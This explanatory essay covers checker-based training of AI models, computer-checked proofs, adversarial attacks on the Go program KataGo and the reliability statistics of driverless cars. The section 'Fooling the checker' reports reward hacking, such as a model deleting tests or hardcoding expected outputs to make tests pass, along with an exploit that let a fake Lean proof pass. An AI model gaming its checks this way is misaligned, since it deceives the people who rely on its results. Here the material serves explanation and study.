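Mathematics has no opponent to play against, so the developers of language models use a checker instead. In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model writes many solutions to a problem and a program marks each one. For a competition problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code, it runs tests. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed and less likely to write ones like those that failed. Nobody has to write a good solution for the model to copy, so the model can find methods its developers would not have thought of.

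A model learns most from a problem when some of its attempts pass and others fail, and it learns nothing from a problem it never gets right, even with a perfect checker. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem with a 50% chance of passing each time, nearly every problem gives a mixture of passes and failures. If the chance is 1%, about 15% of problems do, and if it is 0.01%, only about one in 600 does. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but for problems with checkable answers, developers must keep finding ones that the current model can sometimes solve.

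Answer keys are also limited to problems that someone has already solved. Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from those that a computer can check only if it already has the answer. Competition problems have known answers, so they can be used to train a model, but there is no key for checking a model's answer to an open question.

A proof checker such as Lean is useful both for training models and for working on open questions. Its small core program, the *kernel*, tests each step against the axioms and the results it has already accepted. When an attempt fails, the error message often shows where, so a model can repair that step and try again. The model can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that pass.

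A checker can make a long argument reliable even when its author sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a proof depends on 30,000 smaller theorems, and the author gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without any checking, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in a trillion. With a checker, the author can retry each theorem until one attempt passes, so the whole proof becomes as reliable as the checker.

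### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a project of about that size. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap that took a year to repair, and the first correct proof came out in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to write a proof in Lean. His project has funding until 2029 and aims by then to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

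Anthropic reported that its first attempts failed. Its Claude agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab had built. DAPLab (2026) describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

Each unit of work on the platform was one statement. An agent could prove it by relying on simpler statements, which other agents then had to prove. Lean checked each proof using only the statements it directly relied on, so dozens of agents could work at once without reading one another's proofs, and a failed attempt did not affect the other agents' work.

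The run began on 7 August 2026. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 on the sixth. The agents were bad at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed another one to three weeks for a major part of the argument, but they finished it that evening. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August.

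Lean rejects bad proofs, but it doesn't flag false statements, so agents could spend days trying to prove one. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone started on it. Even so, on the last day one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine, and another agent found a counterexample by computing that case. Such mistakes could waste time, but they could not put a false theorem into the final proof because Lean would reject any proof of it.

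The team then checked the result by recompiling all 29,511 theorems and building them into a single project. The build would fail if the proof relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and not a subtly different one. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

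The finished proof has about 13 million lines, and much of what Lean doesn't check is poor. Claude listed the faults in an assessment that Anthropic published. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19% of the files. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that this proof needed, and Anthropic released the code without comments. Buzzard's project aims to produce a library that mathematicians can read and reuse. The agents did not produce one, but they did finish the proof, which Lean could check.

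They also had an easier task than Wiles, because they were following a published proof. But checking can also reveal errors in published proofs. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of agents put the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into Lean in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* reports that the engineers found counterexamples to an assertion in one published proof. Other proofs of the same theorem remain valid, so the classification stands.

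Lean can also guide the search for new results. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it does with numerical experiments.

### Verifier's law and its weak points

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a rule he called *verifier's law*. Fast, accurate checks let a network take many training steps and learn a lot from each one.

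Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or good tests. His main example of the benefits was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. It would be no disadvantage here if the system did well only on the problem it trained on, which is usually a worry for developers, because people only want the answer to that one problem.

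The law fits the cases in games and formal proof well, but Wei's broader evidence for it is weak. He noted that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that benchmarks with hard-to-check answers would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from checkable tasks, the ones AI solves will mostly be checkable whether or not the law is true. A proper test would have to track AI's progress on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks.

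Some problems are also easy to check but still very hard to solve. Anyone can confirm the two prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding them is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on it. A wrong guess at the factors usually gives a system no hint of how to make a better one. Wei's conditions partly cover this, since one of them is that a checker should be able to rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. But he predicted success only for tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes the law hard to refute. If an easily checked problem stays unsolved for decades, a defender can always reply that it may not be solvable.

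The law also depends on who decides what to check. Keles observed that two people would write different tests for the same software, because each would test what seemed important to them. Wei wrote that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger can read their private messages or whether the site will keep working with ten times as many visitors. Software is therefore only partly checkable, and the unchecked part includes much of what makes it dependable.

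### A superhuman player with holes

Fixed rules and perfect scoring do not guarantee good worst-case performance either. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. At first the attacker would have lost almost every game, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

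The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules in use gave KataGo no points for territory that still had the attacker's stray stones in it. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

The team then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and trained a new attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not see the danger in time. The new attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, and KataGo could not save itself by searching more:

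| Search steps per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last figure is for KataGo without the rule against early passing, which hardly affects its strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 steps. Yet the attacker lost even to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

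Self-play itself is the likely explanation. A program that practises against itself corrects the weaknesses its opponent exploits, but its opponent has the same blind spots. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* adds that, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players converge on a small set of strategies, and practice stops producing new situations. Copies of KataGo probably had little reason to build such rings, so KataGo had little practice defending them.

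KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting some of its practice games from positions that contained the trap. The share was 0.08% from December 2022, and they later raised it to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers, which still beat the repaired program. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, running at 512 search steps per move. It repeatedly made KataGo give away two stones, without needing the ring. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

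So Go also has a long tail of rare positions, even though its rules fit on a page. Ordinary opponents almost never reach them, which is why KataGo can beat every professional and still lose to a trick. The result exposes the weakness only after the game is lost. A model may have similar blind spots in mathematics, but they matter less in formal proof because Lean checks each proof before anyone relies on it.

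### Fooling the checker

Training makes a system more likely to do whatever the checker accepts. If the checker has a flaw, the system may learn to exploit it and score well without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model asked to make failing tests pass can fix the program, but it can also delete the tests or write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs.

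The passing trick against KataGo is close to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues rewarded their attacker for wins under computer scoring rules, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search, even though it could not play Go well. This was useful to them because they were looking for weaknesses, but a developer who wanted a strong player and looked only at the win rate would have been badly misled.

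Reward hacking is worst on the hardest problems, because the model rarely finds real solutions to them, so a larger share of the accepted answers are fake. If the model can't solve a problem at all, every accepted answer is fake, and training on that problem rewards only cheating. A checker that was good enough for easy problems can therefore fail when developers move on to harder ones.

Even Lean has had a flaw of this kind. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a few nonsensical lines that Lean had marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text. For one unusual input, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the entire original. Anyone could combine the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty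 one, and from that contradiction they could prove any statement.

The flaw was outside Lean's kernel, and the fake proof worked only because it relied on the compiler, a dependence that Lean records as an extra axiom. Anthropic's build of the Fermat proof allowed only the three standard axioms, so it would have rejected the fake proof. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits came across the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI models can help find flaws in a checker as well as proofs that pass it.

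## Why does each further gain in reliability cost so much?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it took so much longer because the work is a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

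If Karpathy is right, reliability improves slowly but predictably. A team that needs two years per nine will take six years to get from 90% to 99.99%. But the work needed for each nine depends on how many different situations cause failures and how common each one is, and in some cases each nine takes far more work than the one before.

### What a nine costs in data

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses one of the simplest possible learners. It handles every kind of situation it has seen before and fails on all others, so its failure rate is the share of situations that are of a kind it hasn't seen.

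Suppose there are *K* kinds of situation, all equally common. The chance that *n* examples miss any particular kind is (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*, which gives

unseen share ≈ e^(−*n*/*K*)

To cut this share tenfold, the learner needs about 2.3*K* more examples (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). With 1,000 kinds, each nine of reliability takes about 2,300 more examples, whether it is the first or the fifth. This model fits Karpathy's claim.

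Now suppose that the frequencies follow a *power law*, so that the *i*-th most common kind turns up in proportion to 1/*i*^*a*, where *a* is greater than 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail, with more of the total in rare kinds. Words behave roughly like this. In the text that Hutter examined, more than half of the different words appeared only once. After *n* examples, the learner has probably met the kinds that turn up more often than once in *n* situations, and there are about *n*^(1/*a*) of those. Adding up the frequencies of all the rest gives

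unseen share ≈ *n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*)

A tenfold cut in the failure rate now requires 10^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as much data. That is 100 times as much if *a* is 2, and 1,000 times as much if *a* is 1.5. The table lists the total number of examples needed for each failure rate, leaving out constant factors in the power-law columns.

| Failure rate | 1,000 equally common kinds | Power law, *a* = 2 | Power law, *a* = 1.5 |
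|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 9,200 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

When the frequencies of different kinds of cases follow a power law, a system can reach 90% reliability early, because a few common kinds make up most of the cases it encounters. Reaching 99% and then 99.9% takes much more data. Progress on an open-world problem can therefore stall after an impressive early demonstration, even though the system is learning as well as before.

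Karpathy was talking about work, which includes repairing faults as well as collecting examples. With 1,000 equally common kinds of case, the first nine means learning about 900 of them, the second 90 and the third 9, so each nine takes fewer repairs but the same amount of data. Under a power law with *a* = 2, the number of kinds to learn grows about tenfold with each nine. Neither model keeps both repairs and data per nine constant.

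A developer can still gain nines at a steady pace under a power law if its resources grow exponentially. A company whose total driving data grew tenfold every year would gain a nine every two years at *a* = 2 and every three years at *a* = 1.5. Karpathy's count of two or three nines in five years would fit that, but it is too vague to distinguish between the models.

Hutter found that even if the frequencies fall off exponentially, much faster than any power law, each additional nine of reliability still takes ten times as much data as the one before. The amount of data needed per nine stops growing only if there are finitely many kinds and the learner has already seen most of them. In Hutter's text, which had a limited vocabulary, the error eventually began to fall faster than a power law.

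### Two cars with the same failure rate

A developer can't tell from the failure rate alone which kind of tail a system faces. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined two cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Both cars then drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every fault they find.

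The first car encounters each kind of surprise about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car encounters only 1% of its kinds of surprise, and after all the repairs it goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million. By Hutter's formula for equally common kinds, each additional nine of reliability takes the first car 230 million miles and the second 230 billion. For each car, this distance is the same for every nine, but only the first car's company can afford to drive it.

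Developers could tell the two cars apart by counting how many surprises were of a kind seen before. About 900 of the first car's 1,000 surprises would be, compared with about five of the second car's. Developers who keep finding new kinds of failure therefore have reason to expect further gains to take a long time, even if failures are already rare.

Rare situations can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The car may recognize the person, the pole and the stop sign correctly and still get this wrong. Combinations also multiply quickly, since 20 features that can each be present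 or absent make more than a million different scenes.

### Do real networks learn this way?

Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, because a neural network applies what it learns from one case to similar ones. He still thought it captured a true reason why error falls so slowly with more data.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reached the same formula for a more realistic learner. They treated a network's ability as a long list of separate skills that the network either has or lacks. The network learns a skill once its training data contain enough examples of it. If the skills' frequencies follow a power law, the error falls with more data at the rate in Hutter's formula.

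To test the idea, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 1.4. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average error fell slowly and smoothly. At *a* = 1.4, a tenfold cut in failures takes about 3,200 times the data.

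So the same process can produce both sudden jumps and slow progress. Someone who needs one particular skill sees the system acquire it abruptly, while someone who needs nearly all of them, such as a passenger in a driverless car, has to wait until the system has also learned the rarely needed ones.

The evidence from large language models fits this explanation less neatly. Most of the individual word predictions that Michaud and colleagues examined improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so a typical prediction seems to draw on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' model predicts the benefit of larger networks well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. Each additional nine of reliability may therefore take less training than the formula implies.

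In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied artificial data built up by layers of rules, much as a grammar builds sentences. When networks had to label whole examples and all the rules were equally common, the error stayed high for a long time and then dropped abruptly. When the frequencies in one layer of rules followed a power law, the error declined slowly, at the rate in Hutter's formula. However, when the task was to predict the next symbol, as language models do, the long-run rate depended on the layering of the rules and not on those frequencies. A heavy tail is therefore one cause of slow improvement but not the only one.

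There is some direct evidence of a heavy tail in driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a form of power law closely fits the random variation in how both people and automated vehicles drive, including rare and dangerous deviations. It fits much better than the bell curve that earlier models assumed. This makes the second model more plausible for driving, but it doesn't give a value for *a*, because the size of a driver's deviations is a different quantity from the number of kinds of situation on the road.

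### When common cases drown out rare ones

Further gains could be even harder to achieve. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) considers a network that learns to drive by imitating recordings of people. Many everyday situations have more than one right answer. One driver changes lanes where another slows down, and each recording contains only the choice its driver made.

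Each of these examples nudges the network towards one choice or the other, more or less at random. The nudges cancel on average, but the noise they leave grows with the square root of the number of training steps. The useful signal from a rare situation grows in proportion to its frequency *p* times the number of steps, so it exceeds the noise only after a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*², compared with 1/*p* for Hutter's learner.

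This squares the factor by which the data must grow to cut failures tenfold, from 100 to 10,000 at *a* = 2 and from 1,000 to a million at *a* = 1.5.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion. In their essay, they warn against relying on imitation and ever more data, then direct readers to a Mobileye product as a way round the problem. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but they overstate what it shows when they write of "fundamental information-theoretic limits". In their own model every rare situation has one fixed right answer, so Hutter's learner, which just stores the examples it has seen, would need only one example of each. The obstacle comes from the simple network and training method they analysed, and a better method might avoid it.

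### The separate cost of proof

A system may have a very low failure rate without anyone being able to show it. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of a clean record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*, after *n* trials with no failures

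*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

By this rule, 30 trials without a failure support one nine of reliability, 300 support two and 3,000 support three. Proving each further nine therefore takes ten times as many trials, even if the tail is so thin that each nine is equally hard to learn.

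*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death happened on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

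Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less serious events and for more demanding claims:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

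The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of showing it. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Fleets now have far more than 100 cars, so they can drive the same distance in less time. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure much sooner, so developers can use them as early evidence. But a car that has few minor crashes might still have unusual and deadly ones.

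*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND's estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million miles come from an exact formula that doesn't use the bell curve, and a fleet that drove the 11 billion miles would have about 99 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

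Only cars on public roads can gather evidence over these distances, which creates a dilemma. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that imperfect cars released early might improve faster and save more lives in the long run, but also that one bad crash could end the industry by turning the public against it.

### Why updates weaken the evidence

Strictly speaking, a clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so the most cautious approach is to restart the count of miles with every update. If the fleet of 100 cars got new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates more than about 150 times as high as people's.

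Improving a car therefore undermines the proof that it is safe. Engineers gain each further nine of reliability by finding failures and changing the software, but the statistical proof is valid only if the software stays the same. The better the car gets, the longer it takes to confirm that a change was an improvement. Kalra and Paddock expected each confirmation to take many millions of miles.

Starting from zero is usually too cautious, since most of the software stays the same. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that statisticians who have seen no failures should use everything they know instead of the most conservative bound. One simple way is to count old miles at a discount. Suppose the old version drove 200 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 10 million. The upper bound on the new version's death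 rate depends heavily on how much the old miles count:

| Weight given to old miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.4 |
| Half | 2.7 |
| None | 30 |

The right weight depends on how much the update changed, which engineers have to judge. This is hard for a large neural network, because retraining it on one problem can alter its behaviour elsewhere. The retraining may not even solve the original problem. Koopman suspects that this is a particular weakness of cars in which a single network does everything from processing camera images to steering, because engineers can't easily work out which training data would correct an unwanted behaviour.

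### Ways to make nines cheaper

These formulas assume that a system learns only from its own experience, meets rare situations only by chance, and causes harm whenever it meets something new. Developers can change all three conditions.

Patel argued to Karpathy that much of the decade of work on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already learn from other data. If someone is waving traffic round an obstacle, a model that has learned from much of the internet may understand the gesture without having seen it on the road. Patel concluded that taking such a model into a new field might be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed only in part. He thought the models were still quite fallible and that nobody knew how much of this ability they really got from other data.

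In the equal-frequency model, this kind of generalisation reduces *K*. If each example teaches the system to handle ten similar kinds of situation, each nine takes a tenth as many examples. Generalisation helps less under a power law. At *a* = 2, a system that learns 100 times as much from each example gains one nine, but the next still takes 100 times the data. Generalisation lowers that multiple only if it helps most with the rarest situations, which thins the tail. If *a* rose from 1.5 to 2, each further nine would take 100 times the data instead of 1,000 times.

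Simulation lets developers choose how often rare events happen. At *a* = 2, a car on the road has to go through about a million situations to encounter the thousandth most common kind. A simulator can present each of the first 1,000 kinds once in 1,000 runs, which would be enough for Hutter's learner to gain about three nines. Simulation can also reduce the number of miles needed to demonstrate reliability. If a hazard appears in one mile out of 10,000, then 27,500 simulated miles with the hazard provide as much evidence about how the car handles it as 275 million ordinary miles.

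Both savings depend on how realistic the simulator is and on whether the developers have thought of the hazard. As Koopman put it in 2018, simulation "only tests things you have thought of". If 1% of situations are of kinds nobody has imagined, simulation alone can't take the system past 99% reliability.

A safe stop allows the system to fail without doing harm. Koopman recommends pairing a "doer", the learned system that drives, with a "checker", a simpler conventional program that knows the limits of safe behaviour and takes over when the car is about to exceed them. The checker does not need to know what to do in every odd situation. It only has to recognise that something is wrong and bring the car to a stop. If unfamiliar situations turn up at a rate *u*, and the car notices and stops safely in a share *d* of them, then

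rate of harmful failures = *u* × (1 − *d*)

A car that stops safely in 99% of unfamiliar situations gains two nines of reliability at once, regardless of how those situations are distributed. But the car must first recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, which is difficult. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't trained for. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had never trained in rain or near construction sites. An undetected person would not trigger a stop. A car that stops too readily is also a nuisance, and on a fast road it can be dangerous.

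Instead of giving up after it stops, the car can ask a person for help. If the person resolves a share *h* of the requests safely, the formula becomes

rate of harmful failures = *u* × (1 − *d* × *h*)

Remote help can work no better than the weaker of its two steps, the car asking for help and a person resolving the request. If the car asks for help in 90% of unfamiliar situations and people resolve 99% of the requests, remote help prevents 89% of harmful failures. Better-trained staff who resolved 99.9% would raise this only to 90%. Koopman adds that remote helpers need to know what happened before the call and to have enough time and control over the car to act. A helper may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, which is fast enough when the car is waiting at a confusing junction but not when it is about to hit something.

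A fallback makes a car's reliability easier to prove only if developers can trigger the fallback deliberately. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar situation every 10,000 miles, and its fallback must fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. By the rule of three, developers need 30,000 uses without a failure to show this. Collecting them on the road would take 300 million miles, about as many as testing the whole car. Developers could stage 30,000 emergencies much faster on a test track or in a simulator, but the results would apply to real driving only if those emergencies resembled the unfamiliar situations the car would meet in traffic.

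Koopman thinks that the number of odd situations is practically infinite. He estimates that it will take at least a decade for driverless taxis to handle enough of them without remote helpers, if they ever can. Until then, much of the cost of handling rare situations is wages. Each nine of reliability that a car gains cuts its requests for help per mile tenfold, but the company still has to employ enough helpers for the day when a power cut leaves hundreds of its cars needing help at once.

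## Why did driverless cars take so long, and where do they stand?

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles completed DARPA's Urban Challenge, which required them to obey traffic rules among other moving cars on a closed air base.

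Vehicles went from near-total failure to success in these contests in 19 months, so by that measure driving was solved suddenly. But DARPA had closed the roads to the public, and a team whose vehicle failed lost little more than the prize. Carrying passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel took much longer.

### From demonstration to service

In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, hiring engineers from the DARPA teams. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and started a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers.

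The Phoenix service came 13 years after the Urban Challenge and about six years after the faultless ride that convinced Karpathy the technology was nearly ready. A sceptical essay, *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, quotes Karpathy on an earlier demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986, 34 years before the Phoenix service.

Some companies opened a service and then lost it. Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, was once worth $30 billion and had about 600 cars in three states in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

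California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Uber, Lyft and Apple also abandoned their self-driving projects.

Waymo kept growing. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. It now drives about 50 million miles in three months. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. The company operated in 14 cities in September, after launching in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and in 15 by mid-November. It says it gives more than half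 a million rides a week.

### How companies make the problem smaller

Waymo's cars do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. This makes them Level 4 on the scale defined by SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet. A Level 4 car's *operating domain* is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions in which it may drive itself.

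A company can avoid much of the long tail of rare situations by choosing its operating domain. It can start in a dry city with wide streets, leave out snow and mountain roads, and add one district at a time. Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Expansion can now be quick. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company added that area within a week in October. A company can also shrink the domain as soon as something goes wrong.

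Waymo also makes driving easier for its cars by giving them detailed maps, so a car has a lot of information about a street before it arrives. Waymo updates the maps often, including with construction zones. The sceptical essay suggests that Waymo probably also uses the maps to keep its cars away from streets they can't handle, but it gives no direct evidence for this.

Remote staff handle some of the remaining situations. A car that can't tell which lane to take can stop and ask a person, who may choose a lane or draw a path for it. Karpathy said companies had only moved the human driver out of sight, but he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is about one stop every eight hours of driving, so remote staff can't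 be doing most of the driving.

A Waymo's reliability therefore depends a lot on what counts as a failure. If every request for help counts, Waymo's cars in California fail about once every 200 miles, which is a little over two nines per mile. Waymo's figures for all its cities imply a crash with a reported injury about once every 1.5 million miles, or about six nines. Few of the requests would have led to a crash if nobody had answered, but many would probably have left a car blocking the street. The rate of requests was the same as in the previous quarter, so there is no sign yet that the cars need help less often.

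### How the human comparison works

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest figures cover the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
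| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human crash rates come from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because people crash more often in dense areas. They also raise the human injury rate, because a federal study estimated that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's own count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

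The correction for unreported injuries increases Waymo's apparent advantage. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage there.

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Even if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance. Waymo also combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND calculated that comparing deaths alone would take roughly 275 million miles, assuming no deaths occurred, and Waymo has only just reached that distance.

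IIHS checked the comparison with its own method. It started with the crashes that driverless-car companies had reported from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. By this count, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles.

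The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own 82%, which is good evidence that Waymo's method isn't producing the advantage. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of them. IIHS president David Harkey said the present data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

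The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, its best result in any of the five cities, but IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, a smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, which may explain the gap. Waymo's advantage also depends on how badly people drive in each city. Waymo's injury crash rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An error in San Francisco's human rate would therefore change the result there a great deal.

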